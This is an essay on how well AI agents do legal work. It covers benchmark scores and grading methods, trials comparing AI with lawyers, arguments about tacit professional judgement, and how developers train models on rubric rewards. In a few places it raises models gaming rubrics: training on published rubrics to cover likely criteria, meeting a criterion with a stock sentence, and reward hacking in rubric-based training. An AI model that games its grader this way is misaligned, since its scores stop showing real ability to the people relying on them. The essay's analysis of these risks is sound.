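Gemini 4 Argon missed about two criteria per task on average. Since 27% of its submissions had no misses, the failed ones missed about three each. A reviewing lawyer might have only three small corrections to make if those misses were scattered, but if they all belonged to one issue, the memo had nothing useful on that issue. The published averages can't distinguish these cases.

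A higher average score doesn't always mean many more completed tasks. Geng and Liu built Parthenon, a system that gives an agent written procedures for legal work and automatic checks on dates, figures and citations. With it, GPT-5.5 met 89.9% of criteria, up from 79.8%, and completed 137 tasks, up from 47. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 82.8% to 90.2% of criteria but completed only two more tasks. Parthenon had 1,251 written procedures, as many as there were tasks, so some of the gain might disappear on unfamiliar work. Geng and Liu did take steps to keep the answers out of the procedures.

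### The graders and the missing human score

Grading the 44 models on Vals AI's list takes more than 300,000 separate checks, so AI models do it instead of lawyers. Small grading errors can change all-pass scores a lot. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that a document satisfies, it would reject about 45% of flawless documents when each is graded on 60 criteria. At 2%, it would reject 70%, and a lawyer who never made a mistake would score 30%, barely above Gemini 4 Argon. Graders can also pass criteria that a document doesn't meet, which raises scores.

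AI graders' real error rates can be higher than 2%. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, compared AI graders with three attorneys on 341 criteria from another legal test, which Vals AI runs. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 7.0% of the criteria and wrongly passed 5.6%, judged by the attorneys' majority view. On average, two attorneys agreed with each other on only 83.4% of the criteria.

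If the graders of Harvey's tasks made independent errors at that rate, hardly any submission could pass. Either the graders are more accurate on Harvey's rubrics, or their errors cluster, as the agents' errors do. Drozdov and colleagues found some sign of clustering. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on whether a whole answer passed or failed in 86.7% of cases, about as often as the attorneys agreed among themselves.

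Vals AI averages the results of two graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 4 Argon's score works out to 32.5 tasks out of 120, so the graders must have disagreed on at least one task.

For the November version, Harvey removed 17 rubric criteria that no submission could satisfy and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. Under all-pass grading, a submission must meet every criterion, so as many as 17 of the 120 tasks may previously have had no passing answer. Vals AI also found and fixed a fault that kept the graders from seeing tracked changes in Word files, which lawyers use to show their edits to a contract.

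The biggest gap in the evidence is that Harvey, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis publish no score for human lawyers on these tasks. The best agents would be far behind good junior lawyers if those lawyers scored 80% under the same graders, but about level with them if they scored 30%. Studies that compare AI directly with lawyers use other tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did surprisingly badly in Vals AI's ranking, coming 37th of 44. It scored 5.0% at a cost of $19.37 per task, while Meta's Muse Ember scored 25.0% at 12 cents per task. The gap is far too wide to be chance, and Artificial Analysis also gave Claude Fable 5.2 a low score, 7.2%. Yet its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, is at or near the top of two other demanding legal tests.

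Training may be part of the explanation. Harvey published its public tasks and rubrics partly so that developers could train models on them, and the private tasks have the same mix of subjects. Harvey has also trained an open model, Kimi K3, for long legal tasks and released it as Harvey Tenet. A model trained this way could learn to cover everything a rubric is likely to contain without getting better at legal work in general. Whether this happened with Muse Ember is a guess, but the result is still a reason not to treat the ranking as a measure of legal ability.

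### Whether one missed criterion spoils the work

Harvey defends all-pass grading by arguing that a report which finds eight of ten risks in a deal isn't 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the deal's economics or surface after the sale has closed. Vals AI adds that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may seem sound while leaving out a critical point.

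That argument is convincing if nobody will check the work, but in a law firm a partner usually reviews a junior lawyer's memo before the client sees it, and Harvey itself describes the required output as work for review. All-pass grading also means that an agent fails a task if it misses any one criterion. The rubrics cover formatting choices as well as deadlines and legal conclusions, so an agent can do all the legal analysis correctly and still get no credit.

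Formatting doesn't seem to cause most failures, though. When Geng and Liu sorted GPT-5.5's failed criteria by cause, missing facts accounted for about 23%, wrong or missing numbers and dates for 16%, misused legal rules for 10%, and the form of the document for 8%. About a quarter fitted no category. Drozdov and colleagues found that about 41% of failed legal research answers missed at least one of the most important criteria, and that many of the others lacked a required statute, authority or interpretation.

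A mistake matters more when it is harder for a reviewer to find. A partner can quickly correct a wrong total if the memo shows the figures behind it. But if the memo never mentions a contract, the partner would have to go through the folder to notice the omission.

The two scores therefore matter for different forecasts. When a client uses an agent in place of a lawyer, nobody reviews the work, so the all-pass rate is the relevant figure, and 27.1% is poor even after a generous allowance for the graders. For a firm in which one partner reviews drafts from several agents, the relevant figure is closer to the criterion pass rate. Geng and Liu expect this arrangement, in which lawyers move from drafting to reviewing, and estimate that the agent works roughly 70 times as fast as a person. With a criterion pass rate of 96.3%, agents may already be good enough for such a firm to hire fewer juniors,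 depending on how long the reviews take.

Agents also score higher when they review their own work. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports Harvey's first results, dated 26 May. All-pass rates were 1.5 points higher on average in runs where the agent checked its draft and then changed it, and 1.2 points lower in runs without any review. These differences are sizeable given that the best model scored only 7.1% at the time, but they are correlations, and stronger models may simply revise more.

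### Assignments that give the agent less help

In Harvey's original tasks, the agent starts with the right folder. In Firm Knowledge, a newer part of the benchmark, it must first find the material. *Recursa* (2026) describes a simulated law firm with 46 clients, 266 matters and 9,288 files. For each of 250 tasks, the agent must search the whole collection, work out which matters are relevant and decide whether the evidence it finds is complete and current. It also has to learn how the firm does things, as a new employee would.

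Vals AI's Legal Research Bench requires the agent to find the relevant law and lets it search the web and a database of court decisions. Practising attorneys wrote and reviewed its 413 questions about US law, spending about four hours on each. A typical question describes a client's situation and asks what the client may do, much as Novak's lawyer needed to know whether a voicemail to a state agency counted as a report. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, nine on average, and all its citations are accurate.

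Claude Opus 4.8, the best model that Drozdov and colleagues tested, passed 42.9% of the questions. Without search tools, it passed 8.7%, so most of its ability came from finding and reading the law rather than from memory. By 5 November, according to Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score, 55.8%. Three other models were one question behind on the 208-question test set.

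Results vary a lot by subject. The models' average pass rate was 48.8% in health law and 15.9% in family law, though only 22 questions covered family law. Every model also did worse when it had to reconcile conflicting authorities, such as when courts disagree. Drozdov and colleagues limited the test to questions with an objective answer, so it leaves out strategy, client counselling and negotiation.

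micro1's *LegalReasonBench* comes closest to a real case. It has 50 matters that practising lawyers put together, each with two to five assignments that the agent receives in sequence. In 86% of the matters, something changes after the first assignment, such as a new filing or new facts. Gemini 4 Argon earned 50.8% of the available points and Claude Fable 5.1 earned 50.6%. In about 1,200 runs, no model completed a matter without a miss, and the models completed only 9% of individual assignments perfectly.

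The agents' average scores are more informative than the fact that they completed no matters. A matter has about 38 required points, so an agent that met 90% of them would complete fewer than 2% of matters if its errors were independent. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of Harvey's criteria but earned about half of micro1's points. micro1 puts most of the weight on applying the law to the facts, subtracts points for certain errors, and requires the agent to do its own legal research in 22 matters. On those matters, the models scored 26 to 38 points lower on identifying the right legal rule than on matters where the file supplied the law.

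A good start on a matter also barely predicted how well the same model did on later assignments, so anyone who checks only an agent's first piece of work has little basis for trusting the rest.

micro1 sells data for training and testing AI, so it benefits when a test shows that models need more training. It criticises Harvey's tasks as synthetic, but LegalReasonBench has no published human score either. Zhang and colleagues, who work for micro1, report similar results on two contract tests that the company made with partners. The best models scored 58% on ContractBench, which covers contract review, and 50% on RedlineBench, which covers marking up and negotiating contracts for online software.

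### How fast the scores are rising

The best published score on Harvey's benchmark has almost quadrupled in six months.

| Date in 2026 | Tester | Best all-pass rate | Tasks and grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Harvey | 7.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 | Harvey's private set; several AI graders |
| July | Artificial Analysis | 14.2%, Claude Fable 5 | 120 private tasks; one AI grader |
| October | Vals AI | about 25% | Harvey's private tasks |
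| November | Vals AI | 27.1%, Gemini 4 Argon | 120 corrected private tasks; two AI graders |
| November | Artificial Analysis | 20.8%, Astra for Law 6.2 | 120 updated private tasks; three AI graders; hallucination check |

The July figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), and the October figure from Zhang and colleagues. These figures can't be read as a trend, because the tasks, the graders and the software around the models all changed between them. Both testing companies warn that their current scores aren't comparable with their earlier ones. Such changes can affect scores as much as a new model does. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.4% in Harvey's own run in May and 11.8% in Geng and Liu's run on the public tasks.

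Two versions of one model, scored on the same test, give a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Vals AI measured all-pass rates of 7.1% and 16.3%, and Artificial Analysis, using a different grader, measured 8.6% and 15.0%. In both sets of results, the rate roughly doubled in about two months. Costs have also fallen. Harvey's leading model in May cost about $51 per task, compared with $10.55 for Gemini 4 Argon.

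Other tests show slower progress. Zhang and colleagues report that the best score on Legal Research Bench rose from 48% in July to 55% in October. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results from Legora, which also sells legal AI. Legora found that GPT-6 Astra did nearly 40% better than the previous model at checking the figures in a set of accounts, but only about 3% better on average across Legora's own legal tasks.

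Suleyman's deadline for fully automating most of a lawyer's tasks falls between February and August 2027. To pass half of Harvey's tasks, which requires meeting every criterion in each, an agent whose errors were independent would have to meet about 98.9% of all criteria. That means cutting Gemini 4 Argon's error rate by about two-thirds, which could happen before the deadline at the recent pace. Passing 90% of tasks would require meeting 99.8% of criteria, or making about one-twentieth of the current errors. Errors cluster in some tasks, which makes both targets somewhat easier to reach. But if graders wrongly fail even 1% of criteria, and those mistakes are independent, no agent or lawyer could pass much more than 55% of tasks, however good the work.

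## Where AI already matches or beats lawyers

Harvey's benchmark has no score for human lawyers, but other researchers have compared lawyers and AI on the same work. AI did better on several kinds of work, so a general claim that AI's work is worse than a lawyer's can't support the objection to the forecasts.

### Work on documents

Vals AI published the first of two comparisons in February 2025. Law firms including Reed Smith and Ogletree Deakins contributed more than 500 samples of their work across seven tasks. Four companies entered legal AI tools and chose which tasks to enter them in. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, the human competitors came from Cognia Law, which provides legal services outside the traditional law firm. LawSites reported that they didn't know they were in a study, because the assignments looked like ordinary client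 requests.

| Task | Best AI tool | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 94.8% (Harvey) | 70.1% |
| Summarising documents | 77.2% (CoCounsel) | 50.3% |
| Analysing court transcripts | 77.8% (Harvey) | 53.7% |
| Extracting data from documents | 75.1% (Harvey) | 71.1% |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% (Harvey) | 80.2% |
| Redlining | 65.0% (Harvey) | 79.7% |
| Researching company filings | 55.2% (Oliver) | 70.1% |

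AI outscored the lawyers by 24 to 27 points on the first three tasks, which consist mostly of reading. Its lead on data extraction could be due to chance, since Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025) gives a margin of error of about three points for each score. The tools were also six to 80 times as fast as the lawyers.

The lawyers won at redlining (marking proposed changes to a contract) and at researching company filings, though only one AI tool entered the filings task. Rayan Krishnan, a co-founder of Vals AI, said in an interview that summarising a document by hand now made as little sense as multiplying three-digit numbers on paper, but that he wouldn't want his own lawyer to rely on an AI tool for redlining "out of the box" (Legal IT Insider, *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*).

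The published scores may overstate AI's performance, because companies could withdraw their tools after seeing the results. LexisNexis did so, saying that a product upgrade had made its scores out of date. All the lawyers came from one provider and may not have been typical of lawyers at the firms that contributed the work. But the AI tools are now nearly two years old, so their loss at redlining is weak evidence about current models.

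### Legal research

The second comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), appeared in October and covered legal research. Six law firms contributed 200 questions about US law, with model answers. Lawyers from a US firm had two weeks to answer them and could use any research tool except generative AI. ChatGPT and three specialised legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, answered the same questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

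Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, reports that all four AI products outscored the lawyers, who scored 69%. Counsel Stack scored 78%, Alexi 77%, Midpage 76% and ChatGPT 74%. Scott, in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, reports that AI averaged 80% on accuracy alone, compared with 71% for the lawyers. The gap was smallest for sources, where ChatGPT scored 70% and the lawyers 68%.

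The AI products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 150 of the questions, or 75%. Vals AI adds that AI won by an average of 31 points where it was ahead and lost by an average of nine where it was behind. Those margins would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but the actual gap was about seven, so Vals AI must have calculated them on some other basis.

The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI attributes this to their grasp of context, their handling of several states' laws at once and their judgement in combining sources. One question was whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal, or claim triple damages, if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised these as securities terms and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered about real estate.

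Another question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organisations. It generally doesn't, but there are exceptions. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%, while the lawyers gave a short answer that omitted them and scored 18%. Vals AI suspects that brevity lowered the lawyers' scores throughout, and notes that fewer of their answers scored zero. A busy partner might prefer the shorter answers, but a nonprofit that relied on this one could wrongly conclude that the commission had no power over it.

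Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) objected that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep researching and, apparently, no supervising partner to send weak answers back. Both would probably have raised the lawyers' scores, but would have taken more hours and a partner's time. The AI products also had no chance to improve their answers after feedback. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the best-known research products were missing, which could have raised or lowered AI's average.

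The design of the questions limits the result more. Each one was clearly worded and came with a note on which jurisdiction's law to search, so somebody had already done the work that Novak's lawyer did before he started drafting. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, told Artificial Lawyer that the study didn't test research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the biggest problems.

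### Law professors as judges

Both of these studies scored work against preset standards. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts which of two answers they preferred. Sixteen contract law professors from 14 US law schools wrote questions of the kind that students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the professors' textbook. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give a student.

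The 16 judges made 2,918 comparisons. When they compared a professor's answer with an AI answer, they preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. Every judge preferred AI overall, choosing its answers in at least 56% of cases. Individual professors' answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with AI answers, so the best professor was about level with AI. On average, the judges flagged 12.1% of the professors' answers and 3.5% of AI's as harmful to a student's learning.

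Gemini's advantage was almost as large on questions that test reasoning as on those that test memory, where AI might have been expected to do better. It won 77% of comparisons on questions about particular cases or statutes and 74% on hypotheticals, which ask how the law applies to an invented set of facts. Many hypotheticals have no single correct answer, so the quality of a response depends on its argument.

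Salinas and colleagues tested whether AI won because the professors liked its writing style. They measured seven features of each answer (length, organisation, clarity, nuance, confidence, use of legal references and use of teaching techniques), then used a statistical model to predict the winner from those features alone. Longer answers won more often, but AI won more often than the model predicted, especially when its predicted chance of winning was lowest. Style therefore explains only part of AI's lead, unless a feature the researchers didn't measure explains the rest. Julian Nyarko, the senior researcher, thinks the content mattered. In Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, he said that AI's answers often covered exceptions that the professors left out.

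The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes on an answer and to do no research, which favoured AI. Professors do answer students this way, but a lawyer advising a client would normally look things up. The judges were also the 16 who agreed to take part out of 60 invited, and top law schools were over-represented among them.

The human comparisons date from August 2025. For newer models, the researchers used another AI model as the judge, after checking that its judgments matched the professors' majority about as often as the most typical professor's did. Every model judged this way ranked above the average professor, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first.

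### Lawyers who work with AI

Firms can also give AI to their lawyers, and several randomised trials have measured how much it helps. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues repeated the experiment in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026) with two newer tools, o1-preview and Vincent AI. The first is an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and the second is a legal product that bases its answers on sources it looks up. The researchers gave 127 law students six assignments, including a client email, a contract and an analysis of a complaint. Each student did two assignments without AI and two with each tool, in a random arrangement, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's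 law school magazine.

Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. An earlier version of the paper, covered in LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), reported speed and quality separately. Students finished 12% to 28% sooner with o1-preview and 14% to 37% sooner with Vincent AI. Finishing 37% sooner lets a person do about 59% more work in the same time, so the productivity figures presumably also include improvements in quality. The time figures are therefore a better guide to how many hours a firm would save.

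Quality rose by 10% to 28% on four assignments with o1-preview, and by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the one contract, a non-disclosure agreement. The gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. The researchers counted three hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, about as many as in work done without AI, and 11 in work done with o1-preview. AI improved how the work read more reliably than it improved accuracy, so a brief that looks professional isn't necessarily accurate.

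In spring 2026, Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* described another trial, which four Minnesota law professors ran with about 100 students. Students who used AI to pull together legal sources did that task 50% to 70% better than those who didn't. Everyone then wrote an analysis without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. Finally, all the students revised their memos with AI, which often improved weak drafts but made some strong ones worse.

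Good AI output doesn't always help the person who receives it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students AI assistance with reading complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut their reading time by 30%. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that summaries made the students neither faster nor better, although AI had beaten lawyers at summarizing by 27 points in the February study. In that paper's own trial, people became both faster and more accurate when they used a tool for checking debt cases in which the defendant never responded.

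These trials included almost no practising lawyers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* mentions one small exception, a 2025 test by Tan and colleagues in which four software lawyers saved a lot of time, though the researchers didn't measure the change in accuracy. Experienced lawyers may gain less than students, since GPT-4 helped the weakest students most where it helped at all. But they may gain more if they are better at instructing AI and spotting its mistakes. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 research review, says most such trials use narrow tasks in artificial settings over short periods.

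### Rubrics and preferences

These studies, like Harvey's benchmark, depend on a way to judge the quality of legal work. Harvey uses a rubric. Another option is a preference test, in which an expert reads two documents and picks the better one without having to say why. A rubric shows exactly what a document lacks, but the people who write it have to predict what will matter, and qualities such as persuasiveness are hard to put in a list.

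*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods, rubrics and stated preferences. For 30 tasks from an older Harvey test, Claude Opus 4.6 produced work at three levels of quality, following instructions to be more or less thorough, precise, nuanced and so on. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, assessed the documents, each using the rubric for some tasks and stating preferences for others. The better method would be the one that more often put the three levels in their intended order.

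| | Preference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Intended better document came out ahead (chance is 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Match with the intended order, all lawyers combined (1 is perfect) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per assessment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The second row looks much more dramatic than the first because it combines many votes. If each lawyer is right about two-thirds of the time, a group of them will usually get the order right.

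The better documents also tended to be longer, so the researchers ran 300 more comparisons in which they regenerated the weaker document to reverse the length difference. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, then without it the lawyers would have picked the better document only about 56% of the time, which is close to the rubric's result. Length may still be a fair sign of quality when the extra words cover an exception the shorter document missed.

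*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, makes a stronger criticism. The instructions to Claude raised or lowered every quality at once, but real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. The researchers also hadn't checked these rubrics against graded answers. Harvey supplied the tasks and the rubrics, and one of its employees is a co-author.

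*JudgmentBench* gives a reason to be cautious about rubric scores, though it doesn't prove that preference is the better method. An agent could meet 96% of the criteria and still write an unpersuasive memo, or miss several and write the one a partner would choose. Since AI wrote all the documents, the study can't show how AI compares with lawyers.

### Quality that the client cannot see

Legal work is often what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer can't judge well even after receiving it. If the judge had dismissed her case, Novak couldn't have known whether her lawyer had written a poor brief or the law was against her. She wouldn't have learned much more by winning. Yang and colleagues likewise point out that results in court are an unreliable way to grade briefs, because strong briefs can lose on bad facts and weak ones can win when the law is clear.

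Clients therefore have to rely partly on what they can see, such as a lawyer's reputation and how professional the documents look. AI can now produce professional-looking documents whether or not the content is sound. A blind comparison solves part of this problem because someone who can judge the content chooses without seeing the author's name, so neither a firm's fame nor prejudice against AI can affect the choice. That makes the professors' verdict better evidence than a survey of satisfied clients would be.

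But an expert in a blind comparison sees only the documents. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically took under two minutes to choose, too little time to check citations or read a contract. No expert would have noticed that two competing briefs both left out Novak's voicemail to the state agency. A preference also can't show whether the client ended up better off. To measure that, researchers would have to assign AI's work and lawyers' work to real cases at random and follow the cases to the end, which none of these studies did. They would also have to agree on what to measure. Nyarko, who teaches contract law, told Stanford Law School that academics don't agree on what makes a contract good, and that few people have hard data on which clauses cause trouble later.

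AI can therefore replace lawyers in some tasks when someone else has prepared the question and the documents, and in some of these it does better than the average lawyer who took part. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from completing complex legal work reliably, which the all-pass scores show AI doesn't yet do. A firm can still benefit if its lawyers check the work. Chris Kercher, a litigator at the US firm Quinn Emanuel, told Kahn in 2025 that AI now drafts the memos his firm's junior lawyers used to spend days researching and writing for their seniors. The junior lawyers check the drafts, which Kercher considers better on the whole. He said that deciding whether an argument is sound, or likely to work with a particular judge, still takes judgement that comes from experience.

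## Whether professional judgement can be learned by a machine

Suppose Novak's lawyer also sued for breach of contract, because the plant's handbook promises every worker two written warnings before dismissal and she received none. But the handbook's last page says it isn't a contract, and courts in her state usually accept such a disclaimer. The employer's motion attacks both claims. The lawyer can defend the handbook claim, which he gives a one-in-ten chance, or drop it and use the whole brief to argue that the plant fired Novak for reporting the safety switch. Keeping the handbook claim puts a little more pressure on the employer, but it may also lead the judge to trust the rest of the brief less.

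He recommends dropping it, and Novak agrees. If a colleague asked why, he would say that this judge dislikes padding. But he has kept weaker claims before the same judge and dropped stronger ones, and he couldn't state a rule that fits all these decisions. According to the objection's third premise, a system that learns from text can't acquire this kind of judgement, because lawyers can't fully put it into words.

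### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he argued that there are things people know but cannot tell. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride well. Polanyi thought much professional skill is similar. Textbooks teach medical students the symptoms of each disease, but in his view that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside, which takes practice under a teacher. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", from his later book *The Tacit Dimension*.

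Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person relies on many details while paying attention to the whole they make up. People recognise a face this way, without being able to list the features that distinguish it. If they focus on the details they lose the whole, as a batsman misses the ball by looking at his bat. On this account, Novak's lawyer combines the judge's earlier remarks, the wording of the disclaimer and the overall look of the case into one impression, and any list of reasons he gives afterwards will be incomplete.

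Polanyi accepted that scientists might discover the rules of a skill, such as how cyclists balance, and that studies of movement can identify parts of a skill. But he denied that learning the parts is enough to acquire the skill.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain which work computers had taken over. Because a programmer has to spell out every step of a task, computers took over work whose rules people could state, such as bookkeeping. They had much less success with work that people do without knowing the rules. Autor's examples of such work include breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl and writing a persuasive paragraph.

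Karl Llewellyn, an American law professor, had described a similar kind of knowledge in judges. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he called it "situation sense", meaning a judge's feel for the type of dispute behind a case and what rule would be sensible for it. He thought it helped explain why experienced lawyers can often predict the result of an appeal that the written rules leave open. In Novak's case, a judge with situation sense might see a worker punished for speaking up about a danger, and regard the handbook as a side issue.

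Donald Schön, who studied how architects, engineers, psychotherapists and others work, added in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) that professionals have to decide what the problem is before they can solve it. Novak's lawyer could ask whether the handbook claim will survive the motion, whether making it will lose him the judge's trust, or whether it helps Novak get the clean reference she wants. Each question could lead to different advice. Whoever asks for the best argument for the handbook claim has already decided what the problem is.

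### Learning a skill without the rules

Richard Susskind and his son Daniel, an economist, reply that a machine doesn't have to work as a professional does. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), they call it the "AI fallacy" to assume that a system can match experts only by copying how experts think. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by calculating an enormous number of positions, without anything like a grandmaster's intuition. By the same reasoning, a system could go through thousands of earlier motions and estimate how often plaintiffs did better after dropping a weak claim, without needing the lawyer's feel for the judge.

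Machine learning is a more direct answer to Autor's paradox. Programmers no longer have to state the rules, because a system can find patterns in examples, including patterns that nobody can describe. Autor saw this as a possible way around the paradox, though he found the results at the time uneven. Language models can now write a persuasive paragraph, which was one of his examples of a task that takes tacit skill. They also draft legal arguments, which Remus and Levy had expected to be hard to automate for much the same reason.

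The argument from tacit knowledge therefore doesn't prove that machines can't acquire professional judgement. If nobody can write a skill down, that only means nobody can program it by hand. Polanyi even described an experiment in which people learned from examples and consequences, without a rule, in a way that resembles machine learning. Psychologists briefly showed participants a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon began to expect a shock when those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones came before the shocks.

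The Susskinds' reply leaves open how to tell whether a machine's work is good. If its reasoning doesn't have to resemble an expert's, then its results are the main evidence, and somebody has to be able to measure them. Deep Blue's programmers could do this because a game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

### Feedback in mathematics and in law

In the psychologists' experiment, the shock came right after the syllable. A mathematician with a proof-checking program also finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, but Novak's lawyer does not.

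| | A mathematical proof | Dropping the handbook claim |
|---|---|---|
| When the result arrives | Often within minutes | Months or years later |
| What determines it | Whether every step is valid | The facts, the judge, the opponent, Novak's patience and the decision itself |
| Who can see it | Anyone with the file | After a settlement, often only the parties |
| What checks it | A computer program | Nothing automatic |
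| Chances to try the alternative | Unlimited | None, because the case happens once |

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. Someone must first write the theorem and proof in a formal language, and the program doesn't assess whether the theorem is worth proving. But it lets an AI system try a huge number of arguments and keep the valid ones. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with a computer-checked proof. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training on automatically checked rewards has worked very well in mathematics and programming, but that many other fields have no such check.

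This suggests a narrower version of the argument from tacit knowledge: legal judgement is hard to learn because lawyers and machines seldom find out whether a particular decision was good. Confidentiality makes this worse. Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* attributes much of the difficulty of training models on legal work to the fact that legal data is private.

The narrower version has exceptions, because some legal results are public and definite. *LegalEvolver* (2026) describes an agent rewarded in part for correctly predicting the charge, the article of law and the prison term in criminal cases. A developer could similarly train a model on published rulings to predict whether a handbook claim like Novak's would survive. That would replace one part of the lawyer's judgement, his estimate of one chance in ten.

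It would be much harder for a machine to learn how dropping a weak claim affects the judge's trust, because no court records that effect. A large collection of rulings might show that lawyers who drop weak claims win more often on their strong ones. But better lawyers may also be more likely to drop weak claims, so the pattern wouldn't prove that dropping them helped.

Lawyers have to learn from the same poor feedback, and their judgement may be worse than they think. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 US lawyers to name a minimum goal for a case heading for trial and to estimate their chance of reaching it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more experience were no more accurate. A machine may not need to forecast outcomes very well to match a lawyer in at least this part of judgement.

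### How developers train models on legal work

Law has no equivalent of a proof checker, so developers use rubric grades as rewards in training. Grupen and colleagues intended Harvey's benchmark to be used this way. Harvey has trained its own version of the open model Kimi K3, called Tenet.

1. Lawyers and software create practice assignments in the same form as the benchmark's tasks, with about 50 criteria each. Harvey used about 1,750 assignments and no customer data. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that it hired lawyers to invent mock disputes and to grade how well models reasoned through them.
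2. The model attempts the same assignment eight times.
3. Another AI model grades each attempt against the rubric.
4. Software turns the grades into a single number, the reward. It combines the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, and adds a bonus for a perfect score.
5. Software compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight.
6. It then slightly adjusts the model, so that the choices it made in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
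7. The process starts again with other assignments. Each round of Harvey's training included more than 10,000 attempts, and the whole project took two months on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) gives a standard formula for the comparison in step 5, *A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *r* is an attempt's reward, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. If four attempts earn 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, their values of *A* are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The adjustment favours whatever the attempt that earned 0.9 did, although nobody has said what it did right.

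A model can learn skills this way that nobody has described. But the lawyers who write the rubric still have to describe good work, so tacit knowledge is now a problem for the rubric rather than the model. A criterion for Novak's case could require the memo to recommend dropping the handbook claim, but that assumes there is one right answer. Or it could require the memo to discuss the judge's trust, but a model can meet that requirement with one stock sentence.

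Developers can avoid some of this by asking lawyers which of two documents they prefer, as *JudgmentBench* did, and training a reward model to predict the choice. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models choose between two answers to questions about Chinese law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the better answer in 87% of 1,331 pairs, and in 83% of the pairs that involved legal writing. People who independently judged a sample of the pairs agreed with one another about 80% of the time.

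AI may therefore judge well enough to replace people in much of this training. But the people in this study followed rubrics too, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which a person agreed with the automatic score. This probably removed many of the close cases in which unstated judgement matters most.

Training on rubric rewards raises scores. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes an earlier project with another open model, GLM-5.1, in which the share of criteria met rose from 85.3% to 91.3% and the share of tasks fully passed rose from 5.9% to 12.6%. Harvey found that, out of about 10,000 criteria, the model newly met 243 because it gave exact figures instead of rounding them, 185 because it always produced the document requested, and 70 because it stopped inventing material that wasn't in the file. A partner would welcome all these changes in a junior lawyer,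 but they have little to do with deciding whether to drop a claim.

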